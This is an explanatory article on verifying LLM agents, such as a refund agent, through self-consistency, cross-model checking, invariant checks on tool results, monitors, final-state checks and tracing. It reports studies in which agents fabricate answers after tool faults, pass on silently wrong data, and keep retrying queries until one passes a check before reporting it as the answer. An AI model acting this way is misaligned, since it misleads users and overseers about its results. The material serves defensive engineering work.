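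On difficult questions, answers that agree can still often be wrong. Ding analyzed data from 53 students, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. That error rate was only four points lower than the 52% for its majority answers overall. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, had lower error rates of 42% overall and 28% at high agreement.

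Ding found a similar pattern in a small trial of newer Claude models on 48 of the questions. Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other most often, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. The shop shouldn't expect error rates like these on refunds, because GPQA is designed to be hard and some of its answer keys are probably wrong. It also shouldn't assume that agreement is the strongest evidence of correctness in the most consistent model.

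Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalyzed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree so often. They tested a simple explanation, that a model has a fixed preference for a particular wrong answer to a given question and each sample is an independent draw from that preference. They estimated the preference from other runs on the same question, simulated independent votes, and measured the agreement whenever the simulated majority was wrong. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Differences in preference between runs could account for the remainder, since the students wrote their own prompts. In a separate experiment with five open models and one fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced nearly all of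 the agreement.

Even statistically independent samples can repeat one mistake when the model is prone to that mistake on the question. More samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, and majority voting makes its most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question comes up 40% of the time, a majority vote of five samples is right only 32% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that voting did worse than a single answer on the hardest questions. They call agreement "graded evidence of correctness, never certification", and high-agreement answers in their analysis were right between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

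Changing how a question is presented can expose some errors that repeating it misses. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of them. Part of the agreement between its repeated answers had come from the position of the option. Ganesh and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on a medical test varied by less than half a percentage point between prompt versions, yet its choice changed on 60% of the questions. The shop can test its refund agent in a similar way by reordering the items in an order. An agent that always refunds the first item will correctly refund the leaking kettle in all five runs if the kettle is listed first, but will wrongly refund the clock if the clock is moved to the top.

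### A second model as the checker

Models from different companies may not tend to give the same wrong answers, so agreement between them should be better evidence of correctness than agreement between repeated answers from one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* supports this for numerical estimates.

This 2026 paper reports how strongly errors correlate between two answers, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. In the first of its four data sets, the correlation was about 0.91 for answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Asking a second model is therefore a better check than asking the same model again, but the two models still share many errors.

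Recent leading models also share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with known answers, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

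Suppose the errors of the refund agent and its checker overlap to the same degree. The agent gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An independent checker with the same error rate would miss about 6 of those, but this one would miss about 50. It is still useful, since it catches about 30 wrong decisions.

Adding more judges of this kind helps less and less. Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ). Their three judges are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. No number of judges can raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 here. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be known, not how accurate their vote will be. In this experiment the majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about a point better than the average judge. On a second set of questions, about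 safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

A less similar checker can also be less accurate. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time. A checker that is wrong in a third of cases would delay many valid refunds. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six alone but worse than GPT, Claude and Grok.

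An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered many more models, with 71 on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where chance would give 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also showed that an LLM judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

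Other results are more favorable to checking answers with a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. This is compatible with the 60% figure, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if the first model makes 100 errors, and the second is wrong on 16 of those questions and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of the 16, the overlap is 9.6%. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The errors came from shared assumptions. On one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

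Some of this overlap has causes other than shared gaps in knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of the structure it found in multiple-choice errors to a preference for certain answer letters, and recommends rotating the options. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models sometimes chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Errors also overlap outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

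### When every answer comes from the same page

Most of these experiments put a question directly to a model. The refund agent also relies on what its tools return, and repeated answers often share that input. Suppose the policy search returns last year's rules, which allowed refunds only within 7 days of delivery. The kettle arrived 12 days ago, so the model answers in all five samples that the customer is too late. Another company's model, given the same page, gives the same answer. All six answers apply the page's rules correctly, but the customer is wrongly refused a refund.

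None of the studies above tests this case directly, but repeating a step can reveal only variation that arises in that step or later. If the harness searches once and then samples five answers, agreement shows that the model interprets the page consistently, but not that the search returned the right page, so detecting wrong tool results requires a separate check.

The harness can also repeat the search, preferably with reworded queries. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia and found that paraphrasing a question could change which document the search returned. This happened much more often on questions where the model's answer was also unstable. Disagreement between complete runs may therefore point to an unreliable search, even if the model reads every page correctly. But if the search index holds only last year's policy, every run will find it and give the same outdated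 answer.

Complete runs also repeat the tool calls, so the harness should compare the proposed refunds first and call the refund tool only once.

### What to do with the result

If one run proposes a $40 refund and another proposes $65 for the same order, the shop knows that at least one amount is wrong, even if it doesn't know the right one. This is a reason to hold the refund, but not to pay whichever amount more runs propose, because the model may make the same mistake repeatedly. Answers can also differ without either being wrong. "$40 to her card" and "a full refund for the kettle" mean the same thing if the kettle cost $40, and some requests have more than one acceptable outcome.

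Agreement between repeated answers is limited evidence that they are correct. It makes errors that vary from run to run less likely, but not errors that the agent repeats every time. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, giving varying answers on 60 and repeating the same mistake on 40. Its answers also vary on 50 of the 900 requests it gets right. A check that flags varying answers then flags 110 requests, of which 60 are real errors, and has a false alarm rate of 50/900, or 5.6%. Among the 890 requests that pass, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.5%. If a better model halves the errors that vary, the check will catch 30 of 70 errors instead of 60 of 100, and the same 40 will still pass.

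Using agreement between answers to save money by stopping sampling early is safer than using it as a reason to trust an answer. In a simulation on his data, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus formed. This used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate of the majority answers unchanged.

The shop has to measure how far it can trust a unanimous answer, because this depends on its own model and requests. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. The shop could take a random sample of requests on which all the answers agreed and have a person work out the right refund for each from the original order and the current policy. If the unanimous answers to 300 such requests are all correct, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate among unanimous answers, as long as the model, the policy and the mix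 of requests stay the same.

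## Conditions that tool results and final states must meet

Ordinary code can test a tool's response, or the database after a run, against an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. For example, it can reject a policy page whose expiry date has passed. Comparing answers from several runs can't reveal this error if every run read the same outdated page. More specific conditions can catch more errors.

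### Five kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

A format check tests only the structure of a response. For example, it can require a refund tool's reply to be readable by a program and to contain an order number, an amount and a status. This catches replies that break off halfway and error pages returned in place of data, but it doesn't catch a wrong amount, so a mistaken refund of $4,000 would pass.

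Type and range checks test each value separately. The refund amount must be a number between zero and the $65 that the customer paid, and the delivery date can't be in the future. A wrong value within the range, such as the $65 refund, still passes.

A learned contract is a set of rules that software infers from clean responses. After enough order lookups, a program may propose that item prices add up to the order total, the order number in the response matches the one in the request, and no delivery comes before its purchase. The order-number rule would catch a lookup that returns order 4417 when the agent asked for 4471. But learned rules only describe past examples, so if none of those involved a gift voucher, the first order with one may break the price rule although nothing is wrong. A common estimate of a rule's false alarm rate is 1/(n+2), where n is the number of clean examples on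 which the rule always held. That gives 4.5% after 20 examples and 1% after 98. This is an average estimate, so it is lower than the 95% upper limit from the 3/n rule, which is about 3% for 98 examples.

An exact invariant follows from the meaning of the request and needs no examples. A correct tool never breaks it, so a single violation proves that something is wrong. Some exact invariants apply to one response. For example, a list of orders from May can't contain an order from June. Others link the answers to several related queries, and testers call these metamorphic relations, after a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. Suppose the refund tool can quote an amount without paying it, and the shop gives no discounts on whole orders. The separate quotes for the kettle and the clock must then add up to the quote for both. If the tool quotes $40, $25 and $40, at least one quote is wrong, even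 though each looks plausible and the tester may not know which one it is.

A final-state check tests whether the payment records contain one refund of $40 on order 4471 to the original card, regardless of the agent's closing message. For tasks that change something, this is the strongest of the five checks because it tests the result the customer wanted.

### Counting liver samples

Suppose a research catalog holds 400 tissue samples, including 150 human samples, 60 of which are liver. An agent asks the catalog's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a system accepts from other software, how many samples are human liver. The API ignores the liver filter, perhaps because its documentation misspells the filter's name, and returns 150. The response has the web's standard success code, the right format, and a whole number in a sensible range.

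The harness can expose the error with two more queries, one for "human and not liver" and one for "human". Every human sample is either liver or not liver, so the counts must satisfy:

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

A working API returns 60 results for one form of the filter and 90 for the other, which add up to the total of 150. The faulty API ignores the filter and returns 150 both times, so its results add up to 300 instead of 150.

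Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, call this the count identity. It is the main check in SilentGuard, their system for testing tool results inside the harness. For a query with k conditions, SilentGuard negates each condition in turn and tests whether

N(all k conditions) + N(the same, with condition i negated) = N(the same, without condition i)

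This takes 2k extra queries, or four for "human and liver". Testing only the last condition can miss an error. Suppose 80 of the 400 samples are liver and the API ignores the human filter instead. It returns 80 for "human and liver", 320 for "human and not liver" and 400 for "human". Since 80 + 320 = 400, the identity holds, and the agent reports 80 instead of the correct 60. The error appears only when the harness negates "human", because the API then returns 80 for "human and liver", "not human and liver" and "liver" alike, and 80 + 80 ≠ 80.

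The identity misses any fault that affects all the queries in the same way. If the API always reads "liver" as "kidney", and 45 of the human samples are kidney, it returns 45 for "human and liver" and 105 for "human and not liver". These add up to 150, the total number of human samples, so the check passes and the agent reports the kidney count as the liver count. When Dip and colleagues built an API that gave false counts designed to satisfy the identity, the full check caught only 2.8% of them. Catching such faults requires an independent source of data.

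The check can also fail when the answer is right. An API that ignores "not" correctly returns 60 for "human and liver", then returns 60 again for "human and not liver", so the counts add up to 120 instead of 150. Missing data causes a similar problem. If ten human samples have no organ on record, many databases leave them out of both counts, so a correct API gives 60 + 80 = 140. Rigger and Su used a related method in 2020 to find bugs in database software, and they add a third query for the missing values, but SilentGuard does not. The invariant is exact only if every condition is either true or false of every record, the API handles "not" correctly, and the data stays the same between queries.

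### Silent faults in public APIs

To find out how common such faults are, Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs. They sent each one an unfiltered query, the correct filtered query, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many as it should have. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 APIs they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. In total, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

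Two simpler checks find many of these faults. One compares each filter name with the API's published list and rejects an unknown name before the harness sends the request. The other changes the filter's value and compares the counts. If the count for "human and liver" stays the same when the harness changes "liver" to "kidney", the filter probably had no effect. This second check flagged 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. It is slightly weaker than an exact invariant because two organs may happen to have the same number of samples.

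### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Detecting a bad result helps little if the agent reports it anyway. Dip and colleagues tested this with a local catalog of 400 invented records, for which they could compute every right answer. They wrote 36 tasks that ask how many records match two or three conditions. They then gave the catalog six types of fault, including dropping the last condition, joining the conditions with "or", and adding one to the count. Each fault repeated on every call, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

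| Setup | Wrong number | Right number | No number | Right number when there was no fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| General caution, with permission to abstain | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

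Evidence here means a test result showing that the response can't be right. In one experiment, an LLM judge couldn't distinguish wrong counts from right ones without it. When the judge was given only the request and the response, agents gave wrong numbers in 71.7% of runs if the judge merely advised them, and in 70.8% if the harness blocked every result the judge rejected. When the judge was also given the extra queries, blocking cut wrong answers to 6.1%. Learned contracts couldn't distinguish wrong counts from right ones either, and raised an alarm on 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of healthy ones.

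Extra evidence alone also did little to change what agents reported. The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but when it could only advise, agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those cases. The warnings did have some effect. With an earlier version of the warning, agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

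Permission means telling the agent that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer. Together with a warning, it cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, which suggests that many agents gave a number because they interpreted the task as requiring one. Permission without evidence had almost no effect. With the combination, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, so anyone relying on it would have to test it again whenever they changed models.

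With enforcement, the harness rather than the model decides what happens after a failed check. SilentGuard repeats a failed call once. If the result fails again, the harness deletes the number from the response and tells the agent to try a different query or say that it can't determine the count. It accepts only a number that has passed the check, and after rejecting two that haven't, it ends the run with "cannot be determined". No model gave more than 4% wrong answers under this rule. Deleting the number reduced errors. In a version that left it visible but still accepted only numbers that had passed, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and 24.8% for one model. In about half of those cases, the agent had tried other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question.

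More capable models still gave wrong numbers. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than any of the open models, and the related models Terra and Luna did so in 62.3% and 59.0%. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Terra's was still 53.9% and Luna's was 63.2%. Withholding reduced all three rates to 1.4% or less. Warnings also made these models too cautious, and their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 71.8%. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, accuracy on those tasks fell to 20.4%. The runs used an internal platform at the drug company Genentech, which does not release the logs, so outsiders can't check these figures.

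### The price in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under faults, 95.8% of its runs ended without a number, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one of the six faults, in which the API ignores "not". That fault leaves the agent's own count correct but breaks the queries the check depends on.

The guard's drawback is smaller in a realistic mix of healthy and faulty calls. If a quarter of the calls are faulty, Dip and colleagues estimate that unguarded agents answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while guarded agents answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 68 right and 22 wrong answers without the guard, and about 65 right and 2 wrong with it. For refunds, losing three right answers to avoid twenty wrong ones is worthwhile as long as a person can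 handle the 33 unanswered requests, up from 10.

The 1.7% figure applies only to faults that the count identity can detect. After fixing their method, the researchers wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the identity true.

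Automatic repair, in which the harness recomputes a bad count another way, did well on the original faults, with 57.3% right answers and only 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks, compared with 53 for withholding, and labeled 49 of those 102 as verified. The label makes a wrong count worse because it discourages people from checking it again.

The checks also take time. SilentGuard lengthened a faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled its token use. An LLM judge took 47.2 seconds. The harness can skip some queries by stopping at the first condition that fails, but it must run all of them to pass a healthy result, an average of 5.2 per filtered query. A shop that pays for each API call, or whose order database is already busy, may want to reserve the full check for requests that lead to a payment.

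When a correct query exists, agents can be helped to find it instead of abstaining. On nine of the real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Checking filter names against the published list did just as well on its own, with 21.0% wrong. This check probably helped so much because its rejection message included the valid names, so the agent could correct its query. A shop should start with this check because it takes little work and requires no extra queries to the data. However, it misses errors in a filter's value. When the documentation gave a valid filter name with the wrong date format, every answer that relied on the name check alone was wrong.

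### When the wrong value is plausible

Many tasks have no exact invariant. Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 of 84 operations allowed an exact check beyond the list of names. These included all 43 searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up one record by its number. The refund agent mostly looks up single records this way. If the order tool returns "clock" where the record says "kettle", the error breaks no invariant that a check could test.

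Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, studied errors of this sort in online retail. They took nine automated workflows already running on a company's platform, fed them inputs from real logs, and recorded what each tool returned. At 167 points in the recordings, they prepared three versions of one tool value: the correct value, a plausible wrong value, and an open failure such as an error message. Ten models then took over from the same point in each version and continued freely. The wrong values had the right format and type and fell within a reasonable range, so they would have passed all the weaker checks.

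Visible failures were less damaging than silent errors, where a wrong value looks right. Models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with a visible failure, and 28% to 40% with a silent error. In one run, the recorded article category "Finance, Stocks" became "Pet, Cat". GLM-5.2 accepted the wrong category, treated the lack of finance videos in the user's history as confirmation, and recommended cat food and litter.

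Models explicitly questioned the wrong value and acted on their suspicion in only 21% to 34% of runs. Even then, they often did not call the original tool again, although this benchmark was designed so that a repeated call would return clean data. When models noticed a problem, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs with a repeated call and 38.7% of runs without one. About a third of these runs failed even after a repeated call. One agent recovered the correct time window for a video stream, used it for several steps, and then replaced it with a ten-minute window it had made up.

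The claim that silent errors halve success depends on a strict judge, another language model called GLM-5, which decided whether each task was complete. When six people reviewed 100 runs, their majority accepted 89 answers, while the judge accepted 69. Since 37 of the 100 runs contained a silent error, the reviewers must have accepted at least 26 of those 37, or 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers sometimes accepted broadly relevant answers with unsupported details. The ranking of the three conditions is still credible because the same judge graded all of them, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

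The team also tried a light remedy, the State Checker, which tells the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to reflect on it before using it. They tested it with three models on about half of the cases. The models detected more errors and repeated more tool calls, and GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeated calls. Task success rose only modestly, and it did not rise at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

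### Agents that fabricate after a fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents on 30 tasks built around real files, databases and a local web server. It injects nine types of fault, such as timeouts, denied permissions and truncated results. The faults are mostly visible, and every task has another route to the answer. Four agents, based on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a fault. They recovered the right answer in 45.6% of these runs, admitted failure in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%.

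The type of fault strongly affected how agents responded. After a denied permission, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. After a truncated result, they fabricated in 38.3%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Calling this fabrication is harsh, since $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had. When the researchers kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned, the fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a clear denial.

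Kaynar and colleagues added a Monitor, which combines ordinary code with a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error appears, the model reviews each step and may suggest another approach. Code then checks whether the final answer's main values appear in the tool outputs, and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. After these tests, the language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question. If a check fails, the Monitor sends the agent a correction, which it may follow or ignore when it resubmits its answer.

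With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the language model's check of the final answer, the Monitor reached 54.7% correct answers and 13.4% fabrication. Part of the gain probably came from a stronger model's help rather than from checking, since the two Llama agents improved most. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

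The Monitor reduced fabrication least on truncated results, where fabrication was most common. It lowered the rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the final language-model check did slightly worse than no Monitor, at 40.7%. A truncated result raises no error, so the Monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. Its code also could not detect the wrong total, because the total matched the rows that the agent had received. An exact check could help if the tool can report how many rows match the query, since the harness can then compare that number with the number of rows it received. SilentGuard applies this check to lists.

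### Fields that never arrive

A check on a response can't easily detect information that the tool never offers. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. The auditors had a language model read the documentation and propose likely failures, then ran test queries through an agent. People rechecked 198 test cases covering 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures. Because the auditors looked for failures where the documentation had suggested them, this proportion is how often those suspicions were right, not how often the tools fail in general.

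Of the 91 failures, 52 came from the databases' APIs and 25 from the wrappers, the code that presents an API to the agent as a tool. Few came from the agent's own reading of the data. The division between APIs and wrappers is approximate. For example, the audit lists one missing KEGG function as a wrapper problem, although by its own account the API lacks it too.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, and how easily a check could catch them depends on where the data disappears. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, drops genome-quality scores that the API returns, and a program could detect this by comparing the wrapper's fields with the API's. The API for AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, omits activity predictions that appear on its website, so testing the API's responses alone would not reveal the gap. Some failures are errors of meaning, where code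 has nothing to compare. An agent read a score of 500 from the ChIP-Atlas database as a raw count, but the documentation defines the score as −10 log₁₀(q), where q is a measure of statistical significance, so 500 means a q of 10⁻⁵⁰.

Singh and colleagues did not test any checker during live runs, but they showed that finding some gaps requires comparing the tool with the documentation or the website before it goes into use. They also observed that the agent generally disclosed open failures, such as an unavailable API, but often did not mention that a result might be truncated.

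### Why the results on added checkers differ

In all four studies, agents often passed on bad tool data when it arrived without an error. The results of the three that tested an added checker seem to conflict on how much it helps.

| Study and checker | Could the agent still reach the right data? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dip and colleagues: withholding, invented catalog | Rarely | Wrong answers 74.0% to 1.7%, right answers 16.4% to 2.4% |
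| Dip and colleagues: SilentGuard, real APIs | Yes, with the correct filter | Wrong 89.8% to 21.3%, right 3.5% to 69.5% |
| Kaynar and colleagues: Monitor | Yes, by another route | Fabricated 17.3% to 10.8%, right 45.6% to 56.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: State Checker | Yes, by repeating the call | More errors noticed, modest gain in success |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A checker can raise the number of right answers only if the system can get the right data. In the invented catalog it usually couldn't, so the best outcome was to abstain. SilentGuard produced many more right answers on the real APIs, where a corrected query would work. The benefit of repeating calls also depends on the task. On ToolMaze, a benchmark in which half of the silent faults disappeared after one call, Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice gave 43.7% success, compared with 36.0%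 for SilentGuard. On the invented catalog, where faults persisted, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong.

The checkers also differ in what they give the model. The State Checker tells the model to be suspicious but provides no evidence, so the model has to find it. This resembles the general caution that had almost no effect in the invented catalog, except that in *RITE* a repeated call could show whether the suspicion was justified. The Monitor provides evidence, and its instructions treat an honest report of missing data as correct, so its advice probably also permits the model to abstain. It should therefore be compared with the warning plus permission in SilentGuard's experiment, which also worked fairly well, rather than with the warning alone.

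Kaynar and colleagues let the agent override a failed check and Dip and colleagues do not, but both choices depend on how often the check is wrong. In an early version of the Monitor, a language model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones, so blocking on that check would have stopped almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. SilentGuard blocks only when a check's estimated false alarm rate is at most 1%. None of its learned contracts met that limit, because the best of them rested on 52 examples, which gives an estimate of 1.9%, so SilentGuard used them only for warnings. The shop could likewise block any refund that exceeds the original payment and have a person review refunds that are merely unusual. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a shop with many rules and many requests.

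SilentGuard did no better than earlier methods on τ-bench's retail tasks, because most of the injected faults didn't affect anything the task needed. This result is a reason not to expect too much in customer service.

### Did the refund happen?

A live request has no target state like those in τ-bench, but the shop has the proposal that the customer accepted, a $40 refund for the kettle to her card. Code can test whether the payment records match that proposal. This catches a refund tool that returned a success code without issuing the refund, but it doesn't catch a mistake in the proposal. If the agent proposed $65 by mistake and the customer accepted, a $65 refund passes the test.

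A loosely worded condition can miss an error. Suppose the payment service times out after it has sent the money, and the harness tries again. The customer now has two refunds of $40. A check for "a refund of $40 on order 4471" still passes, but requiring exactly one refund, with a total of $40, would catch the duplicate. Careless retries risk such duplicates. In the ToolMaze experiment by Dip and colleagues, sending every call twice repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

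A final-state check covers only the state its author chose to inspect. If it reads only the refund table, it won't detect that the agent also canceled the clock order or changed the customer's address. The shop can compare the whole database before and after the run and allow only the expected changes. This is easy in a test but harder in a live system, where other customers' orders change at the same time. Emails and messages to other companies may leave no record in the database.

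Which record a check reads also matters. If the refund tool writes "refunded" in the shop's database and the bank later rejects the payment, reading the database will confirm a refund that never arrived. Dip and colleagues list reading back what a tool has written among their exact checks, though they didn't test it. Reading back can also confirm that the harness saved a note, but in either case it will miss a fault that affects both the writing and the reading. The payment company's record is better evidence for the refund, and the shop may need to check again after a few days, when the payment has cleared.

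A final-state check on a refund runs after the money has moved, so it can start a correction but can't prevent a wrong payment. The harness therefore has to check conditions on the amount, the item and the card before it calls the refund tool.

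## Logs, traces and alarms

The checks on tool results and payment records each look at one refund at a time. If a wrong refund gets past them, or the agent slowly gets worse, the shop needs a record of what happened.

A log line records one event, such as "14:02:07, refund tool, order 4471, $40, success, 0.3 seconds". A trace lists all the events of one run in order. An indicator is a number computed from one or more traces, such as the share of today's tool calls that failed. An alarm is a rule based on an indicator, such as alerting an engineer when more than 5% of tool calls fail within an hour. Engineers need the trace to see that a refund was paid before the customer agreed to it, and they can use an indicator to count how often this happens.

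*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes software that builds traces by putting a wrapper around each of the agent's functions, without changes to the agent's code. When a function starts, the wrapper writes a line with the time, the function's name and a summary of its inputs. When the function ends, the wrapper writes another line with the duration and either a summary of the result or the error. Each line has an identifier for the run and another for the operation, which engineers call a span. Spans can be nested, so the span for a refund step may contain a model call and a database write. A summary of the inputs is enough to show that the agent looked up order 4471, but it may not be enough to repeat the step. The paper claims that the wrappers add little overhead but gives no measurements.

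### What the refund trace should record

| Record | In the refund run | Question it can answer later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness | Model release, prompt 31, refund tool 2.4 | Did the wrong refunds begin with a change? |
| Exact inputs and outputs of each call | The policy page as the model received it | Did the model get old rules, or misread the current ones? |
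| Memory reads and writes | Last week's message and the closing note | Did the note say "clock" instead of "kettle"? |
| Timings | Order lookup 0.2 seconds, refund call 30 seconds | Did the payment service hang? |
| Errors and retries | One timeout, then another refund call | Could the customer have received $40 twice? |
| Permissions | The customer's yes and its time | Did she agree before the money moved? |
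| Server | The machine that ran the model | Do the failures come from one group of machines? |

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly keep inputs, results and timings, but less often permissions or the agent's stated reasons. They also point out that recording both ends of an exchange does not link the two records. For example, the shop's trace may contain a $40 refund call at 14:02, while the payment company's log may contain three $40 refunds in the same minute. An engineer can tell which refund belongs to which run if the harness sends the run's identifier with the payment request.

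A missing version field can make a failure impossible to explain. Suppose the developers change the prompt on half of the servers on Monday evening, and the new wording leads the model to refund whole orders. On Thursday a customer complains about a $65 refund. By then the developers have changed the prompt again, so the engineer who replays her request gets the correct $40. The failures look random in the stored traces, because the good and bad runs have the same tools, the same model name and similar requests. If each trace included the prompt version, the engineer could group the runs by version and see that nearly all the bad ones used Monday's prompt.

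An exact copy of the prompt would serve the same purpose as its version number. The trace should also record the model's version for every call, because an engineer can't reliably work it out from the model's answers and an agent may use several models in one run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper model Haiku more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in its detailed logs.

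### Shared formats and a legal duty

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the fields in logs and traces so that different companies' tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the name of a model-call span consists of the operation and the requested model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's own steps. Both documents are marked "Development", so the names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21.

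The field names have changed several times. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. One release replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the shop's alarm counts errors under the old name, it will count none after the upgrade and won't go off. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep their old version of the conventions by default and let users switch. Two parts of one system may then use different names for the same thing, so the trace should also record which version of the format it follows.

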